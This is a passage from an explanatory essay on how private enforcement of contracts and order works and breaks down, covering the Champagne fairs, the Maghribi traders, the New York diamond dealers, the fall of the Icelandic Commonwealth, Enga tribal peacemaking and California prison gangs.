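If δ falls to 0.7, future trade is worth about 19, and a cheat would refuse to pay an award that costs him 20. Victims would foresee this and stop complaining. The judge could save the system by reducing the award to 13, which would cost the cheat about 16. If δ falls to 0.6, future trade is worth 12. Cheating brings in 15 more than honesty, so no award can be both large enough to deter it and small enough that the cheat would pay it.

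The rule about asking first addresses a form of second-order free riding. Checking a partner's record helps deter him from cheating other people, so each trader would rather let others pay for the checks. Under the rule Milgrom and colleagues describe, a trader can complain only if he has checked first, which gives him a reason of his own to do it.

The drawback is that everyone pays to check every deal, even if nobody ever cheats. A state that can seize a cheat's property does not need to keep all its merchants informed. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that states took over enforcement because this saved money as trade grew. Masten and Prüfer later developed a related model of the shift from communities to courts.

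### Could the judge extort the traders?

A judge who controls people's reputations can also demand bribes from honest traders by threatening to report falsely that they have unpaid judgments. In the model, the victim cannot warn others, because nobody hears what happens to anyone else.

Milgrom and colleagues find that the judge may still leave honest traders alone if they expect him, after a first bribe, to come back every time and take everything they could earn. A trader who pays would then have no reason to protect his good name, so he might as well cheat his current partner and give up honest trade. In the example, this earns him at most 23 (25 from cheating minus the 2 for asking). If he refuses the bribe and sits out one deal, he keeps future trade worth 72, so he refuses and the judge loses a fee.

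Preventing extortion takes more patience than preventing ordinary cheating. With a discount factor δ of 0.7, an honest judge could keep order with an award of 13. But a trader who faced extortion would gain more by paying any bribe below about 4 and then cheating than by refusing and keeping future trade worth about 19.

Milgrom and colleagues analyse only this kind of corruption. They think it would be harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide a real unpaid judgment, because the judge and the cheat would both profit and the cheat's next partner would find out too late.

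### Who judged disputes at the Champagne fairs?

The model draws on the fairs of Champagne, a county east of Paris. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns, where merchants from Flanders and France traded cloth and wool for spices and luxuries from Italians and Provençals. Milgrom and colleagues describe European merchants of the period as trading "without the benefit of state enforcement of contracts". They acknowledge that merchants at the fairs did not have to check each partner's record, because the people who controlled entry admitted only merchants in good standing.

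Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, find no private judges at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, and foreign merchants could bring cases at most of them. By the 1170s the counts had appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1220s were holding a court throughout each fair. By the 1260s the wardens could fine people, imprison them and confiscate their goods. Their court was part of a wider legal system. In 1306, for example, a Genoese merchant appealed to the Parlement de Paris, the French king's high court, after the wardens dismissed his claim for payment.

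Merchants could often choose between courts, and town courts had good reason to attract them because court fees were the towns' only regular source of revenue. The priory of St Ayoul at Provins had jurisdiction for the first seven days of the autumn fair. Its court was known for quick judgments and low fees, and had so much business that it usually sat until midnight on the last day.

The counts also protected merchants on the road. After a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to Provins in 1148, Count Thibault II demanded compensation from the regent of France. In the 1240s, after men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants travelling through Italy to the fairs, the count threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants. The fairs brought the counts a large income, which gave them a strong reason to keep merchants safe.

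The fairs suffered when their ruler stopped protecting some of the merchants. France annexed Champagne in 1285, and in January 1297, during a conflict with Flanders, royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. Taxes are an imperfect measure of trade, but records from a toll station on the road from Flanders also show a decline from 1297.

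This is strong evidence against the claim that merchants at Champagne managed without public courts, but weaker evidence against the model itself. A court could seize a merchant's goods during the fair, but not easily after he had gone home. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that merchants usually paid anyway because a defaulter would have had to stay away from Europe's most important market permanently. The cheat in the model makes the same calculation when he decides whether to pay an award.

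Milgrom and colleagues allow that the judge in their model could be a local official rather than a private person, and that a lord could appoint the judges and tax the trade. But they also write that the authorities at the fairs imprisoned merchants caught cheating, which does not fit their assumption that paying an award is voluntary. The evidence is more consistent with a system in which the authorities used force against merchants who stayed, while those who fled lost future trade.

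Sgard (2015) argues in *Global economic governance during the middle ages* that people expected authorities across Europe to enforce contracts and judgments made at the fairs, through a mixture of agreements and power struggles. He adds that merchants had to bargain with the fairs' rulers for guarantees against extortion. The counts had much to lose by robbing their customers, but Philip IV of France, who wanted money and had a war to fight, seems to have cared much less about the fairs' future.

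### Was there a law merchant?

Milgrom and colleagues also relied on a broader claim, taken from earlier work, that by the end of the eleventh century most commercial transactions in Europe came under a *law merchant*, a body of rules that merchants had developed for themselves. If so, merchants from distant cities would have shared a standard for judging one another's conduct.

Edwards and Ogilvie report that legal historians have found no set of contracting rules that all of medieval Europe accepted. In medieval legal documents, "law merchant" usually meant rules of procedure, such as how to settle a dispute quickly and what counted as adequate proof. Even these came from local customs and statutes and varied between trading centres. At the Champagne fairs, the wardens' court was supposed to sit three times a day and allow adjournments of only one day, but a case against an absent debtor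 could take years, and a reform plan of about 1315–22 called for faster hearings.

The legal historian Emily Kadens argues in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant* (2012) that merchants' customs differed from place to place, and that commercial rules became uniform mainly through contracts and legislation. Stephen Sachs reaches a similar conclusion about the English fair of St Ives in *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2006). The fair belonged to the abbot of Ramsey, and merchants brought their disputes to his court. An essay on the history website Brewminate, citing the historian Albrecht Cordes, traces the idea of a uniform law created by merchants largely to polemicists in seventeenth-century England.

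The model can be useful even without this history. Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, mentions the doubts but still sees value in the central result that traders need to know only whether a partner has an unpaid judgment, not everything he has done. The lack of common rules makes the model harder to apply to trade across Europe. If Genoa and Ypres had different rules about when a delivery was late, a merchant from one city could honestly see an unpaid award from the other as unjust. Hadfield and Weingast's boycotts also depend on traders agreeing about what counts as a breach.

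### The Maghribi traders and their agents

The Maghribis were eleventh-century Jewish merchants, many with roots in North Africa, who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Egypt might send pepper to an agent in Sicily, who would sell it and send back the money. The merchant could not see what buyers had paid, so the agent could report a low price and keep the difference, or disappear with the goods.

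Greif (1989) argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that traders deterred their agents from cheating by forming a *coalition*. Members hired one another as agents, shared news about one another's conduct and would not employ an agent who had cheated any of them. His evidence came from the Cairo Geniza, a collection of old papers from a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo.

A merchant whom the agent had never cheated needed a reason to join the boycott. Greif modelled that reason in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993). In a simplified example, an agent could steal 60, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. If an honest agent can always find work, his current and future jobs are together worth ten times his wage, so a wage of 6 is enough to keep him honest.

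Now suppose that one job in five ends each period for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as trade moving elsewhere. An honest agent finds another employer, but a known cheat expects nobody else to hire him. His current job is worth only about 3.6 times the wage, so it would take a wage of almost 17 to keep him honest. A merchant who ignores the boycott has to pay nearly three times as much for an agent he can trust.

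In Greif's model, nobody has to punish merchants who ignore the boycott, because hiring a cheat is a bad bargain anyway. This is true only if each merchant expects the others to avoid the cheat. If they expect only the victim to avoid him, he can find new work as easily as anyone else, and uninvolved merchants have no reason not to hire him. Greif thought this difference in expectations separated the Maghribis from the traders of twelfth-century Genoa, who relied more on courts and on the value of each relationship. He attributed it partly to culture, describing the Maghribis as collectivist and the Genoese as individualist.

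In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie reject Greif's whole account. They argue that none of his examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the Maghribis used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some of the traders belonged to a network of trusted associates, which contributed to informal enforcement.

Much of the argument concerns a handful of letters. One was by Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Greif had cited him as an example of someone whom distant merchants shunned. Edwards and Ogilvie objected that he was accused in a court of law, and that the accusation was of robbing the government.

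Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that the word they read as "court" was *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered, and that Abūn only feared what would happen if the rumours reached the authorities. Abūn complained in one letter that his correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters, and in another that no one in the region would go into business with him. Greif seems to have the better argument here, since Abūn was describing how he was treated by people he had not cheated.

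Another case is less clear. Around 1040, Ya'qūb ibn 'Allān in Fustat accused Yaḥyā, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping money from a sale. Ya'qūb had already appealed to a court several times without success, and in a new appeal he threatened to tell Jewish communities in the east and west what Yaḥyā had done. Yaḥyā wrote that people had become hostile and that those who owed him money were conspiring to keep it from him.

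Greif takes this as evidence that reputation succeeded where the court had failed. But Ya'qūb made his threat in an appeal to a court, so reputation and the courts were not really alternatives. It is also doubtful that the debtors were enforcing a norm, because people who owe money may simply want an excuse not to pay.

The two sides also disagree about how common lawsuits were. Greif counts only four disputes over agency in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts, in all the secondary works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. In an earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), he says that most of their examples of court use came from mandatory procedures for settling dead traders' estates. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving documents are not a representative sample, which is a reasonable concern, since people did not deposit their papers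 systematically. Greif points out in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that in 2008 they called the legal system the main way of enforcing contracts with agents, but by 2012 they had concluded that the evidence could not settle its relative importance.

If the evidence is that limited, it cannot show that the Maghribis relied on courts as much as European merchants did, or how many agents stayed honest because they feared a boycott. The letters do support the more modest claim that cheating one trader could damage an agent's prospects with others. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whose work both sides cite, wrote that this evidence "cannot be so easily dismissed". Greif accepts that courts registered agreements, settled some disputes and made misconduct public. He also denies ever claiming that the Maghribis were an exclusive group that practised collective ostracism, the view Edwards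 and Ogilvie attack.

### When a whole town answered for a debt

A boycott of one person is useless if nobody can recognise him or he is about to retire. In *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange* (2002), Greif argued that medieval towns dealt with this problem through a *community responsibility system*, a form of collective liability. If a merchant from Florence failed to pay a creditor from London, the creditor could ask the court in Florence for help. If the court refused, the authorities in London could seize the goods of any Florentine merchants they could find.

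Suppose the defaulter owes 100 and never plans to trade again. He loses nothing by being excluded, so he has no reason to pay. But if other Florentines earn 1,000 a year from trade with London, they have a strong reason to make their own court collect the debt. The creditor needs to know only where the defaulter came from, and people from the defaulter's home town are better placed to find him. The system also gives a court run by local merchants a reason to treat a foreigner fairly.

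Greif used the Champagne fairs as one of his main examples. Edwards and Ogilvie object that public courts had jurisdiction over merchants there, and that most never had a court run by their own community. The Italians and Provençals began appointing consuls at the fairs only around 1245, and the Flemish never did.

The fair-wardens used collective penalties, but mostly after 1260, when the fairs had already flourished for eighty years. If a debtor left without paying, the wardens wrote to the authorities where he was living and asked them to collect the debt. After at least three letters, they could threaten to ban that place's merchants from the fairs and seize their goods. In 1299–1300 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor replied that there was no debt, and the wardens threatened to ban the merchants of London.

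Edwards and Ogilvie emphasise that the wardens, who were public officials, targeted London, even though the debtor was Florentine, because London's court had refused to act. That is good evidence that merchant communities did not run the system. But the threat still put pressure on a foreign court to collect a debt by putting innocent merchants at risk, which is the incentive Greif described.

The threat often worked slowly or not at all. In one case the London authorities put the wardens off for seven years, and in another the Florentine authorities replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. Merchants from Cahors attended the fairs in 1264 despite a ban. But creditors were willing to pay for the procedure, so they must have thought it had some chance of success.

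Greif argues that community responsibility declined because the growth in trade it had helped to bring about made it unworkable. As towns became larger, a merchant's origin became harder to check and easier to lie about. Merchants also knew less about the people whose debts they might have to pay. Rich exporters could lose valuable goods over the debts of a small trader they had never met, and each round of seizures interrupted trade for everyone.

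In England, two statutes offered an alternative to the system. The Statute of Westminster of 1275 protected people of the realm from having their goods seized for debts they neither owed nor had guaranteed. A statute of 1283 let merchants register debts with public officials, who could sell a defaulter's own goods to pay his creditor. Both statutes depended on officials with authority beyond a single town.

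### Diamond dealers in New York

The best-known modern example comes from Lisa Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), a study of the Diamond Dealers Club in New York. Dealers often hand over valuable stones on credit. They complete a sale with a handshake and a phrase meaning "luck and blessing". Members agree to bring disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators instead of suing. The club first tries to arrange a settlement. If that fails, the arbitrators hear the case in private and do not have to explain their decision.

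The club normally keeps the result secret if the loser pays. If he does not, it can suspend or expel him, and it circulates his name and photograph to diamond exchanges around the world. This closely resembles the judge's record of unpaid judgments in Milgrom and colleagues' model, because other dealers learn about a dispute only when the loser fails to pay.

Family ties gave diamond dealers a reason to stay honest late in their careers. Barak Richman explains in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* (2006) that many inherited their businesses and hoped to leave them to their children, so even a dealer close to retirement had a reputation to protect. Many brokers and cutters had less to inherit, but they belonged to ultra-Orthodox Jewish communities, where they could lose their place in religious and social life for dishonesty.

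Richman's later article *An Autopsy of Cooperation* (2017) describes how this trust broke down as the diamond trade became more global and De Beers, which once controlled most of the supply of rough diamonds, lost much of its power. In terms of the honesty condition, lower profits make good standing less valuable, and more places to trade make exclusion easier to bear. Strong families and religious communities could slow these effects but could not restore the profits that had made a good reputation valuable.

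State courts are also part of the arrangement. New York courts generally hold people to an agreement to arbitrate, and they can turn an award into a court judgment without rehearing the whole dispute. A losing dealer with a house and a bank account in the city therefore risks losing those as well as being expelled from the club. The club also needs the law to tolerate its boycotts, and Richman points out in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms* (2009) that American competition law can treat an agreement among traders not to deal with someone as illegal.

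Bernstein and Richman still have good reasons to emphasise private sanctions. A dealer can leave the country with a fortune in his pocket and sell the stones almost anywhere. A New York judgment may then be worth very little to his creditors. The fear of losing his reputation and harming his family may stop him from leaving. If he stays and refuses to pay, his creditors can ask a court to enforce the award.

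## Why did Iceland's order collapse?

Iceland's chieftains became harder to discipline once their followers had no other chieftain to turn to, whereas the problem with diamond dealers was that they had gained other places to trade. In the twelfth and early thirteenth centuries, a few families took control of most of Iceland. They then fought one another for a generation, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted the king of Norway as their ruler. Scholars broadly agree on this sequence, but not on whether the order collapsed from within or because of outside pressure.

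### From thirty-nine chieftaincies to seven lords

Kerekes and Williamson, in *Discovering Law*, count thirty-nine chieftaincies from about 965, with nine further seats on the Law Council. *Sigurðsson, Viking Friendship* (2018), a review of one of Sigurðsson's later books, gives a starting figure of fifty-some, which competition had reduced to seven by the early thirteenth century. The old chieftaincies still existed in law, but one man could control several of them.

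For a long time no chieftain ruled a whole district. Byock dates the change to the late twelfth century. *From Charismatic Power to State Power* (Jakobsson 2016) describes an early case in the north, where Gudmund Thorvaldsson gained control of two chieftaincies and in 1190 used them to abolish the local spring assembly, saying he wanted to avoid conflict there. Similar lordships arose in the neighbouring district, in the south under the sons of Jón Loptsson, and in the west under the sons of Hvamm-Sturla, known as the Sturlungs.

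The Church unintentionally helped the Sturlungs. In 1143 almost half of Iceland's chieftains were also priests. The archbishop in Norway banned priests from holding chieftaincies in 1190, and two rival families in the west chose careers in the Church.

By 1220 a few families controlled most of the country. They collected tribute from farmers, including a sheep toll and a cheese toll. But a lord often ruled on behalf of other men who still legally owned the chieftaincies. Jakobsson thinks this made the new lordships inherently unstable, because they lacked both tradition and legal recognition.

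### The wars

The Sturlungs were the most powerful family, and they fought each other first. Snorri Sturluson, whom Jón Loptsson had fostered after the dispute over the 240 cows, went to Norway in 1218. Earl Skúli, the most powerful man there, was planning an expedition to Iceland because of a quarrel over Norwegian merchants. Snorri talked him out of it by promising to settle the matter himself, and became a royal vassal. Jakobsson thinks Snorri mainly wanted to increase his own power.

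Snorri's nephew Sturla Sighvatsson was more ambitious. In the 1230s he offered to pacify Iceland for King Hákon, and planned to become its sole ruler as the king's official. He drove Snorri abroad in 1236. Two years later he captured Gizur Thorvaldsson, a southern chieftain, at a meeting and made him swear allegiance. Once free, Gizur joined forces with Kolbein Arnórsson, a northern lord, and defeated Sturla in a battle that killed him and his father.

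Snorri came home in 1239 against King Hákon's orders. Hákon suspected him of supporting Skúli, who was then in revolt against the king. Hákon wrote to his retainer Gizur, and in September 1241 Gizur's men killed Snorri.

Sturla's brother Thord returned from Norway in 1242. He fought Kolbein at sea, and in 1246 he defeated and killed Kolbein's successor. That left two rivals, Thord in the north and Gizur in the south. Both were royal retainers, and they sailed to Norway to ask the king to settle their differences.

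Hákon kept Gizur in Norway and sent Thord home in 1247 to bring the Icelanders under the crown. Thord largely made peace, but a bishop complained that he was working only for himself, and the king recalled him in 1250. Hákon then divided the task among three men, including Gizur, and the fighting resumed. In 1253 one of Thord's followers, who had married a daughter of Sturla's, burned down Gizur's farm to avenge Sturla. The fire killed Gizur's wife and three sons. By 1258 the king's other two representatives had died violently and Gizur had left the country.

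Iceland submitted one region at a time. Farmers in two northern districts acknowledged King Hákon in 1256. He later made Gizur an earl and sent him back to win over the rest, but Gizur was reluctant to mention taxes to the farmers he depended on. In 1261 the king increased the pressure by giving one of Gizur's districts to a rival. The north, the west and part of the south submitted in 1262, Gizur's home district in 1263 and the east in 1264.

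### How the safeguards failed

Farmers lost the freedom to leave a bad chieftain for a rival. According to the review of *Viking Friendship*, by the early thirteenth century ordinary householders had to follow whichever lord dominated their area.

The concentration of chieftaincies also made it easier to block the courts. Thirty-six of the chieftaincies each named four judges, who drew lots for places on the four quarter courts at the Althing. A lord who controlled six chieftaincies named twenty-four judges, an average of six per court, which was just enough to block a verdict. If seven lords had shared the thirty-six chieftaincies equally, each would have had about five, so almost any lord could have blocked a verdict with one ally. The Fifth Court could still break the deadlock, but that did not help a winner too weak to enforce its decision.

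An arbitrator had to be someone neither side dared to offend, with little to gain from the dispute. Jón Loptsson could fill this role in the 1180s, but by the 1220s the men strong enough to arbitrate were competing with the people who needed them. When Jón's son Sæmund died in 1222, Jakobsson reports, Sæmund's sons felt they had to let Snorri decide how to divide the inheritance. Snorri used the position to advance their sister's claim. She soon married Snorri's nephew Sturla, which greatly annoyed Snorri and helped turn the two men against each other. By 1246 only the king was clearly stronger than both sides, and he wanted to rule the country himself.

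Verdicts against a great chieftain also became much harder to enforce. When there were thirty-nine roughly equal chieftains, one who defied a judgment might face thirty-eight others. With only seven, he could face at most six, and if two of them supported him, the sides would be three against four. Enforcing a fine might then mean starting a war that the plaintiff could easily lose.

When an outlaw's friends were as strong as his pursuers, they also had less reason to do as Friedman expected and abandon him. In 1222 a bishop's supporters killed Sturla's elder brother, and Sturla and his father hunted them down. Followers of Sturla's uncle protected one of the men Sturla and his father most wanted. According to Jakobsson, this began the conflict among the Sturlungs that dominated Icelandic politics for more than a decade.

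### What caused the concentration?

The sale of chieftaincies to rich men is the simplest explanation, and it probably let power concentrate. But it does not explain why the great lordships appeared so late, since chieftaincies had been saleable long before. Purchase also plays little part in Jakobsson's account of how the Sturlungs rose. Their mother obtained a chieftaincy for her eldest son through her relationship with another chieftain. His brother Sighvat took over a northern lordship when its holder entered a monastery, and Snorri pushed aside his mother's relatives. Wealth may have helped, but so did marriage, alliances and force.

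A second explanation starts with the tithe, a compulsory church tax that the Althing introduced in 1096 or 1097. Runólfsson (1991), in *Ordered Anarchy, State and Rent-Seeking*, argues that the tithe made rent-seeking more profitable for chieftains than cooperation. Rent-seeking means using political power to gain income without giving anything in return. Chieftains who owned churches could sell legal and religious services together. They became local monopolists, in effect small states, and began to compete for territory. Runólfsson also published the argument under the name Solvason, in *Institutional evolution in the Icelandic Commonwealth* (1993).

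*The Decline and Fall of Private Law in Iceland* (Long 1994) gives a libertarian account of the collapse. A quarter of the tithe was for the upkeep of churches. Most churches stood on private land, and the landowner received this money. A farmer could switch chieftains and take his fee with him, but the bishops decided which church received his tithe. Long concludes that owners of church land no longer needed their followers' goodwill, and used the income to buy up chieftaincies, whose number was fixed.

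The first part of that conclusion is hasty, because under the honesty condition a chieftain who loses a follower loses the same fee whether or not he owns a church. Church income matters because it lets him survive the loss and outspend a rival who has no church.

The timing is also a problem for the theory, because the first regional lordships appeared nearly a century after the tithe. Families may have needed that long to build up their wealth, but showing this would require evidence that those with the most valuable churches later took over the others.

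Iceland's order had a weakness of its own, because its most powerful members could vote themselves a guaranteed income. Only chieftains could vote on laws at the Althing, which adopted the tithe. Long, like Kerekes and Williamson, defends the order by arguing that this compulsory tax undermined otherwise sound institutions. But Runólfsson himself says that population growth and the chieftains' roles as arbitrators and church owners had already strengthened their position, which they used to introduce the tax.

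Long thinks that new chieftains could have challenged the great families if the law had not capped the number of chieftaincies. That might have worked in 1100, but by 1220 a newcomer would have had to protect his followers against a lord who could raise an army.

Sigurðsson emphasises *territorial lordship*, in which a chieftain had power over everyone in an area instead of over the people who had chosen him. This explains well why competition stopped protecting farmers, though it partly describes the change instead of explaining its cause. The Church's growing wealth also contributed to this change, since many independent farmers became its tenants. Jakobsson adds that the Church, as the first territorial hierarchy in Iceland, gave secular lords an example of how to rule an area.

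### Did Norway bring the order down?

Sigurðsson argues that Hákon deliberately recruited as many chieftains as possible as royal retainers. Each gained a powerful ally against his rivals but gradually had to hand over his chieftaincies in return. Retainers also came under a law that had the king, or someone he appointed, judge disputes between them. From 1242, they asked the king to judge their quarrels with other chieftains too. Even the leading Icelanders were weak by Norwegian standards, as *Slímusetur in Early Icelandic Law* (2023) points out, so royal support could easily decide a contest between them.

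Friedman suggests that Iceland also imported the idea of kingship. Chieftains had traditionally fought over particular rights and could become allies afterwards, but in the last decades they seemed to be fighting over who would rule the country. Sturla's plan fits this. But Icelanders had already known about Norwegian kings since the settlement. One man now had a realistic chance of ruling Iceland, so the concentration of power may explain the ambition better than foreign ideas do.

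The order of events is the best evidence for telling internal failure apart from outside intervention. Sigurðsson, in *Friendship between Chieftains*, finds that power had been slowly concentrating since the settlement and that the king became active in Icelandic politics only around 1220. A few families already controlled most of the country by then, so the king cannot have caused that earlier concentration.

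King Hákon may still have made the wars longer. The most suggestive evidence comes from 1247–1250, when Thord largely pacified the country and the king then called him away. If Hákon had left him there, Iceland might have ended up with a ruler of its own. But Thord had royal backing, so we cannot tell whether he could have succeeded without it. It would help to know whether lords who never became retainers fought less than those who did, but there were so few of them that the comparison could not settle much.

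Most likely, internal changes destroyed the old balance and the king determined what replaced it. *The Process of State-Formation in Medieval Iceland*, an earlier article by Jakobsson, concludes that a monarch's rule began to seem the only guarantee of peace. Without Hákon, Iceland would probably have come under one Icelandic lord or a few regional ones rather than returning to thirty-nine competing chieftaincies.

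### How deadly were the wars?

Friedman thinks people exaggerate how violent the collapse was. He cites an estimate of about 350 people killed over 52 years in a population of some 70,000, which is 6.7 deaths a year, or 9.6 per 100,000 people. Gogłoza puts the population at 60,000, which would raise the rate to 11.2. The murder rate in the United States was between about 9 and 10 per 100,000 in the late 1970s, when Friedman was writing, so by this estimate the years that Icelanders remembered as intolerably violent were about as deadly.

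The count relies on sagas about powerful men, so it may omit killings among poor farmers and servants. It probably also omits many people who died later from wounds, or from hunger after raiders took their animals. If the true number of deaths was twice the count, the rate would be 19 to 22.

The average also understates the death rate in the worst years. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 of the 350 deaths fell between 1235 and 1258, when the fighting was most intense. In a population of 60,000, the rate for those years would be about 18 deaths per 100,000 people a year.

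The two figures also measure different things. Battle deaths make up much of the Icelandic total, whereas the American figure counts murders and excludes soldiers killed in war. The late 1970s were also unusually violent in the United States, where the rate had fallen to about 5 per 100,000 by the 2010s. However, modern surgeons save many victims who would have died in the thirteenth century, which favours Friedman's argument.

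Long infers that Iceland must have been even less violent before the wars. It may well have been, but nobody has a comparable count for the earlier period.

Even an accurate low count of killings would not show that the order was working. A farmer who is afraid of a powerful lord may give up his sheep or land without anyone being killed. To judge the order, we would want to know how often people without powerful friends received compensation, but the sagas contain too little about them to tell. The figure is better evidence that Iceland did not fall into general slaughter. Most people survived the wars, and relatively few deaths were enough to end the old order because so many of the dead belonged to the families that ran it.

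### What replaced it

Jakobsson reports that by the early 1270s two of the great chieftains of the 1260s were serving as royal governors, and he remarks that little seemed to have changed. Sigurðsson writes that many features of the old political order disappeared almost overnight. Both descriptions can be true because many of the same men remained in charge but now received their power from the king.

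A new law code, *Járnsíða*, replaced the Commonwealth's laws in 1271. A second, *Jónsbók*, followed in 1281 and was closer to traditional Icelandic law, perhaps because people had disliked the first. The codes abolished the office of chieftain. The Althing lost its power to make laws and became purely a court. A royal commissioner headed the new administration, with two lawmen and probably two to four sheriffs.

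Sigurðsson says that submission brought peace. Leading families still quarrelled, but on a much smaller scale, and they increasingly stood together against the Church. They also needed ordinary farmers less. As royal officials, they now had to prosecute people they had once defended. *Changing Layers of Jurisdiction and the Reshaping of Icelandic Society c. 1220-1350* adds that the chieftains' feasts and gifts had spread some of their wealth among the farmers. When the feasts and gifts ended, the aristocracy bought farms from its former followers, and more people became tenants. Around 1300, householders wrote to the king to complain of the country's poverty.

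Leading families stopped using arbitration for their own disputes, though farmers kept using it for a while. Árni Thorláksson, who became a bishop in 1269, soon began to arbitrate for them. The king's officials objected because they were entitled to a share of the fines and lost income when people settled outside the courts. By about 1300 arbitration had almost disappeared.

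## Why does private enforcement weaken as stakes and power gaps grow?

Four pressures can weaken private enforcement. Some people may become too powerful for anyone else to discipline, as a few families did in Iceland. Cheating may become so profitable that the usual penalties no longer deter it. A group may grow too large for its members to know who has cheated, or new weapons may let a few people fight without anyone's permission. These changes often happen together, so it is hard to tell from a single case which one weakened enforcement most.

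### When cheating pays more

Under the honesty condition, a trader whose good standing is worth 90 and whose frauds come to light half the time expects to lose 45 by cheating, so he will turn down a chance to steal 30. If he could steal 300 and his good standing were still worth 90, he would take the money. Better detection would not stop him, because he would lose only 90 even if he were certain to be discovered.

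If his good standing had also become ten times as valuable, he would have 450 at risk and would stay honest. Growing wealth therefore weakens enforcement only when the gains from cheating grow faster than the value of the relationships a cheat would lose. The same imbalance can arise when good standing loses value, as it did in the diamond trade.

The Enga of highland Papua New Guinea seem to have grown in both numbers and wealth. The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) summarises research by the anthropologist Polly Wiessner and Nitze Pupu, an Enga law graduate. About 350 years ago, traders brought the sweet potato, which allowed people to raise surplus pigs. Families moved to the most fertile land, and large wars followed. Around 1850, clans began to give pigs to their enemies to make peace. Exchange networks grew to involve 60,000 people and hundreds of thousands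 of pigs, and Wiessner says that people developed ways of making peace so that the exchange could flourish. The value of staying on good terms thus increased along with numbers and wealth. The dates and figures are approximate because this history relies on oral tradition.

A gold mine changes the balance in another way, because the royalties go to whoever can establish a claim to the land. O'Regan (2026), in *Does extreme rainfall trigger tribal violence in PNG?*, found a concentration of violence near Enga's Porgera gold mine, where people have long disputed land and royalties. Kabuni, in *Enga tribal violence*, reports that clashes at Porgera in 2024 killed up to 30 people and involved 17 tribes. A claim to royalties can be worth far more to a clan than good relations with its neighbours, and custom has no standard payment of pigs for settling a dispute over who owns a mine.

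O'Regan's map cannot show that gold caused the fighting. He also blames guns, weak policing and people displaced by floods and landslides. But the pattern fits Wiessner and Pupu's 2012 warning that a new round of warfare could begin over natural resources.

### When people no longer know who cheated

Suppose news of a fraud reaches fifty people. In a village of 100, half of the cheat's future partners will know about it, but in a town of 5,000, only one in a hundred will. If his future trade is worth 90, he risks losing 45 in the village but less than 1 in the town.

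Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, model traders located around a circle. The distance between two traders can represent geography, kinship or differences in what they know. Traders who are close together meet more often, and news about past conduct is mostly local. Trade between distant people may still be more profitable because they have different things to sell, so the most valuable partners may be those whose past conduct a trader knows least about.

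A community can punish a cheat only by refusing to deal with him, so the penalty cannot exceed the value of his future dealings. A court can take his property, but its officials usually know less about the trade than other merchants do. Masten and Prüfer find that communities and courts tend to support cooperation in different kinds of transaction. They also find that community sanctions make courts more effective, while the presence of courts weakens community sanctions.

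A court can weaken boycotts by making it safer to deal with a known cheat. Suppose a trader would lose 90 if all ten of his partners dropped him after a fraud. If a court opens and six of the ten keep trading with him because they could sue, he loses only 36 from the boycott. Unless the court's expected penalty is at least 54, he has less to fear than before. A community that relies on a court may therefore find it hard to go back to boycotts if the court stops working.

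Masten and Prüfer use the model to explain why state courts replaced merchants' own institutions in Europe. Better ships made long voyages cheaper and safer, which changed the mix of goods and partners in long-distance trade. They argue that this change first favoured community enforcement and later undermined it, even without any change in the strength of states. The first half of this argument is doubtful, given the evidence that public courts served the Champagne fairs from early on. Masten and Prüfer acknowledge that real institutions mixed the features of communities and courts.

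California prisons are a more recent example. In *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014), the political economist David Skarbek describes how inmates once relied on a *convict code* that required them to pay their debts and never inform on one another. A man who broke it lost standing, and others might rob or attack him. The code worked while prisons were fairly small and many inmates knew each other by reputation. As the prisons filled with strangers, gangs took over much of the enforcement.

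A newcomer now had to associate with a group, usually of his own race, which would check his past and answer for his conduct. If he bought drugs on credit and did not pay, his own gang might cover the debt and punish him so that the seller's gang would have no reason to attack. The seller only needed to know which gang the buyer belonged to. This collective liability solves the same problem as the medieval practice of seizing a merchant's goods for his neighbour's debt.

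The timing supports part of Skarbek's argument. California had roughly 24,000 prisoners in 1980 and more than 170,000 in 2006, and gangs became much more important over that period. But the Mexican Mafia, usually considered the first major gang, dates from 1957, so the later growth explains the spread of gangs better than their origin. Racial conflict and the drug trade also grew. California's women's prisons, which hold far fewer people, have no comparable gangs, although male and female prisoners also differ in other ways.

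In both the model and the prisons, reputation among individuals weakens as the number of people grows. Private enforcement can survive this by becoming more organised. However, inmates who needed a gang's protection also had to accept its orders, including orders to fight.

### When force decides more

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) models when rivals can coexist without a ruler. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include gang wars in Chicago during Prohibition and gold miners defending their claims in California. He argues that such a system can be stable only under certain conditions.

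Let F₁ and F₂ be the effort that two sides put into fighting. Their relative success is

p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m.

In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer explains that p₁ and p₂ can be either the two sides' chances of victory or their shares of the prize. The exponent m, the *decisiveness of force*, measures how sharply an advantage in fighting strength turns into an advantage in winning. It might be low where high walls may keep out an attacker with three times as many men, and higher on an open plain.

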